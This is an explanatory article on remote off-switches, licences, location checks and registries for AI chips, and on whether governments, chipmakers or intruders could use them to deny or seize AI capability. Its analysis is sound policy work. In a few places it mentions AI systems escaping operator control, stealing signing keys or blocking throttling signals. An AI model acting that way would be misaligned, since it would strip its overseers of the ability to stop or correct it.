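# Remote shutdown of AI chips and compute registries: could they be used to seize or deny AI capability?

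## What the controls are and what seizure would mean

AI chips are high-end processors, distinct from those in phones and laptops, that companies install in data centres to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia is the dominant producer worldwide, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Governments, chipmakers and researchers have proposed ways to locate these chips, record who owns them, and switch them off remotely. Most proposals aim either to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China, where the United States restricts their sale, or to halt a dangerous AI system in an emergency. The same tools would give whoever holds them power over the machines on which AI depends. Whether the holder could use them to take AI capability, or to deny it to others, depends on what each tool does and who the holder is.

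### An order to stop

Suppose an official in a national government signs an order at nine in the evening that all AI chips operated by one company must stop by midnight. The company operates 20,000 chips. Some are in a building it owns, some are in a data centre abroad, and some are rented by the hour from a cloud provider.

The official first needs to know which chips these are and where they are, and without a list has to ask the company. Sending people to unplug the machines takes time and, for the building abroad, another government's consent. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the electricity quickly, even against an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. On-site backup power also kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in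 two recent events. Unplugging a whole building stops any unrelated work inside it, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives as a reason to keep AI chips separate from other computing.

A command sent over a network would avoid these obstacles, provided the chips obeyed it.

Large AI systems run on clusters, which are groups of many chips linked to work on one task. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) calculated that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips that Amazon's cloud business had recently announced would draw more than 25 megawatts, before counting storage, cooling and the network. The invented company's whole stock of chips would fit into one such cluster.

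Each chip runs firmware, low-level software that its maker can usually update after the sale. The update channel is an obvious route for a stop command, so it needs protection against outsiders. The maker digitally signs each update or command with a secret number called the signing key. The chip checks the signature against a matching public number it stores, and rejects anything that fails. Anyone who holds the signing key can instruct the chip, because the check confirms only that the right key was used, not who used it or whether a court approved.

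The official also wants proof that the order reached the right chips. Attestation, a cryptographic proof of a chip's identity and the software it runs, can supply part of this. Modern chips can already attest to their identity, as Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

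### Why compute can be governed at all

Compute is the processing capacity available for training and running AI. Tim Hwang drew attention to its political importance in 2018, and Sastry and colleagues later gave the argument its present form. They compared compute with the other inputs to AI development (data, algorithms and skilled people) and judged it the easiest to govern.

Compute is detectable, they argued, because tens of thousands of chips need an industrial building, heavy cooling and as much electricity as tens of thousands of American households. It is excludable because whoever possesses a chip can stop others from using it, even if only by the crude method of disconnecting it, and because two users cannot use the same processing capacity at once. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption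 method in the 1970s. Compute is also quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second.

The fourth property is that few firms make it. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of AI chip. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. A government that wanted a feature in every new AI chip would need to persuade or compel only a few companies.

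The argument has gaps, several of which were pointed out by the people who made it. A satellite picture can show a data centre but not what runs inside it. An owner could also build underground, though nobody had yet demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so control over older abilities weakens first, while the most capable systems may still need the largest clusters. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites estimates that the harder mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely enough, and warns that manufacturing may stay concentrated for only about that long.

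The four properties would help a government that wanted a rival's machines as much as they help an inspector looking for smuggled chips. Sastry and colleagues called compute governance a double-edged sword that could also prop up the powerful and entrench authoritarian regimes. Several of them worked at OpenAI, a large user of compute. In a shorter summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that it was healthy for readers to suspect a bias towards AI developers.

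### Locating, switching off, listing

The mildest controls only locate chips. Location verification usually works by having a server at a known place send a signal, to which the chip replies with its authenticated identity, and the delay shows the farthest away it could be. This is meant to catch chips that a buyer in one country secretly re-exports to another. The Chip Security Act would require a check of this kind. By November 2026 it was part of the Senate's version of the annual US defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The check would show officials where a diverted chip was but not let them disable it, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista* (2026) noted. A modest design change would make disabling possible. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability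 to restrain AI, suggests that new chips should have to attest to their location to function at all. If such a chip stops whenever the check fails, whoever runs the check can disable it.

An off-switch is any mechanism by which someone other than the operator can stop a chip, either by sending a command or by withholding a permission. In the version that Sastry and colleagues sketched, a small processor on the chip holds a signed certificate that serves as an operating licence, which a regulator renews from time to time. When the licence expires, the chip stops or slows down. This would make the midnight order easier to carry out in one respect, because the official could decline to renew the licence and would not have to send anything to the chips. However, the chips would keep working until the current licence ran out. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) gives theft and diversion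 as reasons to build a switch into the chip itself. It also cites the possibility that the risks change quickly, for instance if a leading laboratory found that a common way of developing AI produced power-seeking systems able to make bioweapons.

Off-switches of this strength are still largely proposals. Sastry and colleagues described their enforcement ideas as highly speculative. Two years later, Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and placed enforcement built into the hardware among the least mature. Nvidia says, in a company post quoted by the newsletter *Kill Switch Or Chaos?*, that its processors do not have hardware switches for disabling them remotely and should not have them. US congressman Bill Foster nevertheless plans a bill for 2027 that, Infobae reported, would make each advanced chip verify a licence before connecting.

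A compute registry is a central record of AI chips or large clusters, with their owners and locations. Sastry and colleagues described an international registry in which producers, sellers and resellers report every chip transfer, auditors check the records, and each chip carries a unique identifier. Governments have so far built only parts of such a system. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report the existence, location and computing power of large clusters, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. A US rule of November 2026 produces a list of customers rather than chips. It requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries to identify their end users, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

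### Denial and seizure

Denial means stopping someone else from using compute, without gaining the use of it. Seizure means taking control of compute in order to use it. Discussions of "kill switches" often conflate the two, and the invented order shows why they should be distinguished.

If the off-switch works, the company's 20,000 machines stop and its work halts, but the official gains no compute. The machines are still in the company's buildings and connected to its network. To use them, the official would have to take the buildings, find people who can run a cluster, and restart the machines under new management. Physical possession matters a great deal. Sastry and colleagues observed that even a hacker who gets into someone's cluster is easy to expel once the owner notices.

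If the chips are rented, by contrast, a cloud provider that cuts the company off regains the use of working machines, which it can use itself or rent to someone else. *The Closing Window* recommends limiting direct sales to small buyers and steering them towards remote cloud access, so that AI hardware stays in a small number of large data centres that governments can track. This would make tracking easier, but it would also increase the share of the world's compute that a few data centre owners, or a government able to instruct them, could redirect without moving any machines.

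Threats also blur the line between denying capability and seizing it. An owner who believes the shutdown switch works may agree to run jobs for whoever controls it, or hand over a model, to keep their chips running. The switch's controller then gets much of what seizure would have brought without sending the shutdown command.

A registry lists where chips are, how many are at each site, and who their registered owner is, but it cannot shut them down. A government that already has police and a legal pretext for seizure may find this information more useful than an off-switch, because it wants the machines in working order.

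Rules about which workloads may run come closest to command of the machines. Sastry and colleagues described chips that would start a job only after several parties had each signed it cryptographically. They cited as precedent the permissive action link, a lock that requires more than one authorised person to unlock a nuclear weapon. The scheme spreads power as long as the signatures stay in separate hands, but someone who gathered them all could approve their own jobs and refuse everyone else's. That person could keep a chip idle by refusing to sign, but to run their own program on it they would still need its operator to comply, whether willingly or out of fear.

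### Who might hold the power

Sastry and colleagues use "policymaker" for any authority able to set the rules, ideally a legitimate one, and they include companies and coalitions of states. The term is too broad for questions of seizure, because these actors would face different obstacles to sending a command.

- A government acting under its own laws, where courts and a legislature can object. The United States is the obvious case because American companies design so many of the chips, and Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, asks whether the rest of the world can stomach an American power to shut them down. Governments already go after single AI firms by other means. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to blacklist the AI developer Anthropic under a procurement statute, and a federal judge found that this was likely unlawful retaliation, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have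 The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*.
- The head of a government acting alone. A judge may need days to rule and a signed command could take effect in seconds, so a leader with access to the key could have the result before anyone else had a say.
- A chipmaker. It can already update its own firmware, and Sastry and colleagues noted that licences would let chipmakers enforce their own terms of service automatically.
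- A group of states that share the keys or act through an international body. Joint control makes it harder for one member to act alone, but it can also give every member with a veto great power over everyone's technical progress.
- An intruder who steals the keys. Sastry and colleagues had in mind both human attackers and AI systems acting against their operators' wishes. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argued that even tracking features would open chips to manipulation and targeted attack. An intruder might deny compute on a huge scale but, with nobody to send to the buildings, would struggle to keep the use of it.

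Writers take four broad positions. Some want chips to report their location but carry no remote switch, and others think nobody should build such controls. A third group argues that sharing control among several parties would prevent a monopoly. A fourth holds that the danger depends on the design, especially on who holds the keys and what limits their use. Writers also disagree about whether cutting off rivals could leave one actor in control of AI, how much a registry would add to powers that states already have, what the record of other remote controls shows, and whether safeguards would still restrain whoever holds the keys in the kind of emergency the controls are meant for.

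## How location checks, licences and off-switches work

Remote control over an AI chip can range from knowing roughly where it is to stopping it altogether. Between these extremes, the controller may be able to slow the chip down or block only some kinds of work. No published design lets the controller run its own programs on someone else's chip, so these mechanisms are much more relevant to denying AI capability than to seizing it.

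### Location by timing

In a timing check, a server called a landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is a short message the chip has not received before. The chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign its reply.

The time a chip takes to answer a server limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the formula D = 200 × T, where D is the greatest possible distance in kilometres and T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds. The 200 is the approximate speed of light in optical fibre, in kilometres per millisecond. A round trip of 10 milliseconds allows at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within about 1,000 km. Radio signals travel faster than light does in fibre, so a cautious inspector could use the speed of light in a vacuum,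 about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 1,500 km. Under either limit, a chip that answers a server in Tokyo within 10 milliseconds cannot be in Shanghai, which is more than 1,700 km away.

One landmark places the chip somewhere within a circle, and several place it where their circles overlap. The precision depends on how close the landmarks are. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), which tested timing on rented chips, narrowed one chip's position to 79 km where landmarks were dense, and another's to 298 km where the nearest honest landmark was farther away. That is precise enough to tell most countries apart, but not to find a building.

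A quick reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one proves very little, because internet traffic takes detours and an owner can add delay deliberately. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km, although the straight-line distance is about 7,500 km. After experiments with real connection times, IAPS thought that honest owners' chips might fail to prove their position in more than half of cases if the check used the stricter figure, the speed of light in a vacuum, although better calibration could reduce this. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden location whenever the timing cannot rule that out. That may be reasonable if the result is a telephone call or an inspection, but if the chip has to pass the check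 to work, the same rule would shut down the chips of honest owners with slow connections.

The method also has gaps. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that it works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it cannot track chips during shipping and warehousing. A chip sends no reply if it is switched off or in a data centre cut off from outside networks for security. A reply also does not show who is using the chip or what for.

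Requiring a chip to sign a challenge with a secret key would expose non-working replicas that could pass a visual inspection. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme used such replicas, with serial-number stickers, to stand in for the missing servers during inspections. Someone with physical access to a chip may still be able to defeat the check by extracting the key. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by small physical peculiarities of its hardware instead. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

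Of the mechanisms in this section, timing checks are the closest to ordinary use. A rudimentary prototype already works on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, and Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which is small compared with chipmakers' profits. They think the method could be ready in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated two to four years.

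A timing check alone gives whoever runs it information about a chip's location but no way to act on it. In Nvidia's version, the landmarks are Nvidia's own servers, so the company would presumably have the results before any government did.

### Licences that run out

An operating licence works more like a prepaid meter. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a deliberately minimal version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update, including to chips it has already sold. The licensing cycle has four steps.

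1. A regulator writes a small file that names one chip, carries a licence number and states an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The regulator signs the file with its signing key.
2. When the chip starts up, it checks that the file names the right chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has already used, and that the signature is genuine.
3. The chip stores the licence number, so that nobody can use the same licence twice, and counts down the allowance as it works.
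4. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it does no further computation until the owner supplies one.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. At an illustrative speed of 1.5 billion cycles a second, that is just under eight days of continuous running. Designers could meter other things, such as energy use or data moved to and from memory. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because the aim was only to turn chips on or off.

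The chip does all its checking locally and needs no internet connection, which is why the method is called offline licensing. An owner of disconnected machines could collect the chips' identity numbers, email them to the regulator and carry the licences to the machines by hand.

Because each licence names a single chip, a regulator could withhold licences from only one company. How soon its chips stopped would depend on how many licences it had in reserve, so larger allowances would reduce the owner's paperwork but delay a shutdown. Petrie expected owners to stockpile licences for this reason, and suggested that regulators require attested proof that a chip had used its old licences before issuing more.

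The design also gives the chipmaker power over licensing. The chip recognises the regulator by a public number in its firmware, and the chipmaker signs the firmware. The chipmaker could therefore replace that number in a later update and change whose licences the chip accepts. Petrie argued that chipmakers should not decide who gets a licence because they would have a conflict of interest, but under this scheme their signing key could still override the regulator's key.

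Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six. The scheme depends heavily on rollback protection, which prevents an owner from reinstalling older firmware that has no licence check. Nvidia's public documents indicate that the H100 has it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the H100's protection is probably too weak for governance purposes. If so, the scheme would need new chips.

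RAND, an American research organisation, described a version in which an expired licence cuts the chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance instead of stopping it completely, as Ansari reports. To illustrate, the company with 20,000 chips in the earlier example would be left with roughly the output of 200, enough for small jobs but useless for training a leading AI system. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent. Its customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a processor they already own.

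The holder of the licensing key therefore gets full denial under Petrie's design and partial denial under RAND's, in both cases after a wait.

### Thousands of switches on one chip

When the licence check is a single step in firmware, a skilled attacker who bypasses it can use the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, also by Petrie, proposes spreading the check across thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data between parts of the chip. Even a few broken parts make a chip produce faulty results, so an attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

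Each block gets its own licences. The block generates a random number, which the chip passes to the authoriser, usually through the owner. The authoriser signs a licence valid only for that number and sends it back. The block checks the signature and adds to its stored allowance, which falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

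Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half of one per cent of an H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks the transistor budget looks tight once designers add the defences that smartcards and payment terminals need against attackers who study a chip's power use. Nobody has built the design, so this has not been measured.

This is a stronger means of denial than the firmware version because the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, and each licence is valid for only one random number, so an owner cannot stockpile licences. After a power cut, a whole cluster would need the authoriser's approval to restart. An authority able to interrupt the electricity, even briefly, would not have to wait for the allowances to run down.

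The other feature is that the authoriser's public number is part of the chip's wiring, so no later update can change it. The chipmaker therefore cannot substitute another authority after manufacture, but if someone destroyed every copy of the signing key, the chips would never work again. To guard against this, Petrie proposes encrypted backups in several places, specialised secure hardware to hold the keys, and strict control over who can enter the sites.

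One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, each of which needs two licences a day. That would require two billion signatures daily, so software would have to approve almost all of them without human attention. Cutting off a company could then be as simple as editing a list. The paper mentions domestic regulators and countries in an international agreement, but doesn't specify who would make such decisions. Whoever did could deny owners all use of their chips, even owners with more than enough skill and money to defeat a firmware lock.

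### A supervisor beside the chip

Off-switches and licences of these kinds treat all work alike. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) proposed a more selective approach, called FlexHEG, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for ARIA, a British government research agency.

In a FlexHEG device, a second processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. This guarantee processor can read all data and instructions going in and out, encrypt what leaves the device, sign statements about what the chip has done, and enforce rules. A rule might limit the computation used to train one model, require safety tests at intervals during training, or require a licence only for very large jobs. The guarantee processor could also take over the timing check described above. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding location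 verification to a finished FlexHEG would take less than a year.

Both processors and the chip's memory sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure. If someone tries to open it, a detection system wipes the secret keys, and designers could also have it blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues specify that this system must be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Someone controlling a FlexHEG chip remotely could therefore idle it but not destroy it.

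The rules are in firmware, so they can be changed after the chip is sold. Who may change them is a separate choice, which could range from the chip's owner alone to a group of states. To keep devices current and secure, the guarantee processor could require regular firmware updates and block the chip if one didn't arrive. The report gives three months as an example interval, but this is adjustable. The requirement has the same effect as an operating licence, because whoever signs the updates can idle every chip by not issuing one. If the same party could also shorten the interval, it could cut the wait before the chips stop from months to days.

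FlexHEG makes physical capture less rewarding. Its rules could require a trained model to be encrypted before it leaves the device, so that only certain other devices can decrypt it. Soldiers who carried off the machines would still be subject to whatever rules the guarantee processor enforced. But the party that set those rules could decide which data centres can run a given model.

Petrie and colleagues were confident that some variant of FlexHEG was feasible, but expected early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. Ansari adds that nobody has yet worked out how much performance the chip would lose when every input and output passes through a second processor. A working FlexHEG would let whoever sets its rules see what a chip is doing and where it is, and block its use as narrowly or as broadly as the rules allowed.

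### Slowing a chip down

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) object to full shutdown because it also stops harmless work on the same chip and suits only a threat that is certain and severe. With colleagues at Princeton University, they looked for parts of a chip that could instead reduce AI performance by adjustable amounts.

The team chose to restrict the memory system. A chip running a large language model spends much of its time moving data, and it keeps the data it needs soonest in small, fast stores called caches. The team restricted the main shared cache's size, response time and data delivery rate, as well as the rate at which the processing units can reach their local memory. Cutting one of these to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80 per cent.

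Each cache change also slowed mainly one stage of a language model's work. The model first processes the user's text all at once, then generates its answer piece by piece. A smaller cache greatly slowed the first stage but barely affected the second, while a slower cache did the opposite. Lowering the chip's clock speed also worked, but the team set it aside because it slowed every kind of work.

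All these results come from a simulation of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. Nobody has built the controls into silicon. The simulation suggests that performance would settle at its new level within about 80,000 clock cycles, a small fraction of a second, and that the extra circuitry would be negligible. The signal to throttle could come from a detector on the chip, or an outside authority could send a signed one. Ma and Forzani do not specify who that authority should be.

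Throttling a chip mainly delays its operator, who can wait longer for the same results or switch to a weaker model. An authority might use throttling more readily than an off-switch because it is milder. A rival whose machines ran 10 per cent slow might also have trouble telling interference from an ordinary fault, although the paper does not test this.

### When silence is enough

A stop command reaches a chip only if the controller knows how to contact it, the network carries the message, and the chip is switched on. An owner who expects the command can disconnect the machines and keep using them. The outside signal in the throttling proposal has the same weakness, and Ma and Forzani accept that an AI system or a hostile person might try to block it.

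A licence reverses this. The chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission, as a train brakes if the driver lets go of a dead man's handle. Petrie chose this arrangement for the embedded design because an "off" signal can't reliably reach chips that are shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place. Under a licence, hiding a chip from the network cuts off its permission, so it eventually shuts down.

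| Mechanism | To stop a chip, the controller must | If the controller sends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Timing check alone | Use some other power, such as a court order | The chip keeps working |
| Stop command or throttling signal | Get a signed message to the chip | The chip keeps working at full speed |
| Firmware licence | Issue no more licences | The chip halts or slows once the stored licences run out |
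| Embedded security blocks | Leave the blocks' requests unanswered | The chip halts when its allowance is spent, or sooner if it loses power |
| FlexHEG with compulsory updates | Issue no update, or one with stricter rules | The chip halts when the update deadline passes |

If a cable breaks or the office that holds the key burns down, chips controlled by stop commands keep running, while chips that need licences all stop when their licences run out. Petrie suggests making licences last for days and arranging backup ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices.

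The difference between a stop command and a lapsed licence also matters in a dispute. Sending a stop command is an act that a court can forbid in advance, whereas letting a licence lapse is a failure to act, so the owner needs a court to order a renewal while the machines stand idle. The owner has to go to court either way, but with a licence the controller wins by default if the court is slow.

Licences are poorly suited to stopping chips quickly, however. Suppose again that the official wants 20,000 chips to stop between nine in the evening and midnight. If each licence lasted seven days and the expiry times were spread evenly over the week, only about 360 chips would stop by the deadline (an illustrative calculation). A large training job might stall sooner, because it depends on many chips working together. To meet the deadline, the licences would have to last only a few hours, and the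 company would then depend on the authority's goodwill and computers several times a day.

### What exists and how long the rest would take

Ansari's ratings, published in April 2026, range from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari based them on published descriptions, not new tests, and chose the more cautious source when sources disagreed.

The mechanisms already in use are mostly administrative. They include export controls, physical inspection, monitoring of electricity use, and cloud companies' ability to suspend customers' accounts. Ansari classes software-based location checks and chip registries as "near-term", meaning that they need engineering but no fundamental research. Hardware off-switches, licences enforced by the chip, on-chip metering and FlexHEG fall under "requires R&D", Ansari's category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack a working prototype.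 Ansari thinks the engineering for remote disablement also needs research, and calls the politics speculative because many states would not accept a foreign power's ability to turn off their machines.

The least mature mechanisms are largely the ones that an international treaty would need most. A national regulator can compel companies to report and punish them for lying, so it can manage with bills, records and inspections. A treaty partner has no such authority over another state and would have to rely on evidence from chips that state holds, which its engineers might be trying to falsify. Current security features were designed to protect cloud customers from one another, and do little against an owner with a laboratory. In the designs Ansari reviewed, the H100's secure mode also covered only one chip at a time, while a leading training run uses thousands. The evidence also has to satisfy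 the other side without revealing commercial or military secrets.

Ansari thinks the hardware need not be impossible to break. Even a state with advanced laboratories would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one, and it might be enough if inspectors could find traces of the attempt. A hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacturing would be more serious, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

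New designs then have to displace the chips already in use. The development and deployment times that Ansari cites add up to five and a half to eight years, so work begun at the end of 2026 would reach wide coverage between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Old chips will not wear out much sooner. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where only about 0.45 per cent a year were replaced because of hardware faults.

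The share of compute outside the system would still shrink as newer and faster chips arrived. As an illustration, if the world's total doubled every year and every added chip carried the control, the uncontrolled share would fall to a half after one year and a sixteenth after four. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that a significant fraction of global capacity will stay outside any such system for a substantial period. O'Gara and colleagues particularly value methods that work on existing chips, since the uncontrolled stock grows with every year of delay. In the meantime, an off-switch would work best against companies that had bought the newest machines, while a rival with a large stock of older ones could keep running them.

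## The view that chips should be tracked but not switched off

The Chip Security Act would help American officials find AI chips abroad, and its supporters say it would not give anyone a way to disable them. Its House sponsors include Bill Foster, a Democrat, and Bill Huizenga, a Republican. Breaking the bill's rules would count as breaking existing export control law, so the government would respond to a missing chip with fines, prosecutions or a refusal to allow more sales, and would not send the chip a command.

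### Many chips and few people checking

Smugglers brought an estimated 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies on AI safety. Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the known diversion was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had, Infobae reported. Both could be right, because a trade worth billions may still supply only a small share of China's computing capacity.

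Location checks would also do nothing about chips that the US government allows into China, and these legal sales could be much larger than smuggling. By 11 May 2026 the US Commerce Department, which administers export controls, had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, more than six times the smuggling estimate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. None of those chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments to China of the H200, the model it had won permission to sell there.

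A stronger argument for tracking is that few people look for missing chips. About three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on the team that makes sure it follows US export law, according to a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. The investigation also reported that Taiwanese authorities had charged a group, including an Nvidia employee, with using forklifts and shipping containers to smuggle large Nvidia systems into China.

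The case of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, shows that site visits may not establish where all of a company's chips are. In November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had visited Megaspeed's 12 sites in three countries and found everything in place. Bloomberg then compared trade records with the inventory Nvidia had given the US government. Infobae's *Nvidia sabía* (2026), relaying Bloomberg's findings, reports that the inventory left out 50,000 chips that Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed equipment. Nvidia replied that it had since found the missing equipment in other warehouses, but did not say how much or where. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China. It is under criminal investigation in the United States, and in November 2026 the Commerce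 Department put it on a trade blacklist.

A location check might have quickly settled the matter for any of those chips that were running. It would have been little help with chips stored unplugged in a warehouse, and investigators would still have had to find the building.

### Why supporters think a location check is harmless

CAIS Action Fund argues that a timing check can only estimate where a chip is. The chip's owner would install it as a software update, and it would run separately from the chip's main work, much as temperature monitoring does. It could not show which models the chip was training or what data it was processing. A chip taken to a forbidden country would keep working at full speed. Operators already record each chip's temperature and power use, which can reveal more about their business than a rough location would.

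The group says the check would place a chip within about 50 miles (80 km). In the tests on rented chips described earlier, only the better result was that accurate, but even the poorer one would usually be enough to tell whether a chip was in Malaysia or China.

Supporters also argue that tracking would allow more trade. If the United States cannot tell which buyers pass chips on, it can either tolerate smuggling or restrict sales to whole regions, including honest customers. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July draft of the bill, suggested that better detection could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries.

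Later events lend this some support. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring export licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A buyer in Malaysia can therefore lose access to chips without having done anything wrong. However, the rule was also meant to stop Chinese companies renting chips in foreign data centres. Tracking would not have made that part unnecessary, because a chip in Malaysia would pass every location check even while a customer in Beijing was using it.

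### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements new, untested and "potentially infeasible". The bill's sponsors had claimed since May 2025 that the technology already existed.

Nvidia's own position is harder to establish. Former congressional staff told Semafor that in 2025 the company had said locating chips was impossible without entirely new technology, and had warned that owners could easily fake the results. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relayed their account. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could certainly locate chips, but had never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically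 feasible to develop".

These statements conflict less if they use "feasible" in two different senses. A chip can report its rough location, since a basic prototype already works on the H100, but nobody has shown that millions of chips could do so reliably while some of their owners were trying to cheat. Trade associations wanted the technology validated at global scale before any law required it. CAIS Action Fund replied that this was circular, because nobody would deploy the checks at that scale without a requirement. A gradual rollout, starting in the countries where smuggling is most likely, would produce the missing evidence, and the bill allows the Commerce Department to set different requirements for different regions and companies.

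The bill also accepts methods other than timing checks, including periodic inspections and formal statements from trusted American companies that all their chips are accounted for. These alternatives would help operators of secure data centres that have no outside network connection. According to MIT Technology Review, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, concluded in September 2026 that the timing method was the cheapest option. The magazine itself described the method as the hardest to evade. The finding on cost is consistent with the earlier estimate of at most $12.5 million a year to run the servers, which is about a quarter of one per cent of the lower figure for the value of chips smuggled in 2024.

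But the Commerce Department would choose among the methods and might not pick the best one. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be unannounced. An owner who knows the date could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the weakness is plain from the bill's wording.

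### Fleet Intelligence

While Congress debated a legal requirement, Nvidia built its own tracking tool. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence as software that let customers monitor their chips' performance across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could be used against smuggling.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud providers that specialise in AI will have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. This is meant to let the US Commerce Department audit them. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. It says the tool covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs, which is fewer than smugglers are thought to have taken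 to China in 2024 alone. The companies most likely to smuggle also have the least reason to join voluntarily.

Besides Nvidia, at least the cloud provider and the Commerce Department will therefore see some of the data. The announcement, as CBS News reported it, doesn't specify how much detail the auditors will receive, how often they may look, or whether they may share the records with police or intelligence agencies. A cloud provider in Singapore might reasonably want to know this before installing the software.

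Nvidia is imposing this requirement as a seller and didn't need a new law to do it, because it can withhold new chips from a cloud provider that refuses. So any limits Congress writes into the Chip Security Act would bind the Commerce Department but would not necessarily restrict what Nvidia asks of its customers.

### What the bill rules out

CAIS Action Fund says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. FDD Action, an advocacy group that takes a hard line on China, says in its *Action Alert* (2026) that the Act ensures the required mechanisms do not affect how chips function. Both claims rest on a single clause that is weaker than they suggest.

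In June 2026 Huizenga offered the Act as an addition to the House version of the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The text provides that nothing "may be construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require mechanisms that might hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area. The Act therefore does not order the Secretary to require either feature, though it does not forbid the Secretary from doing so.

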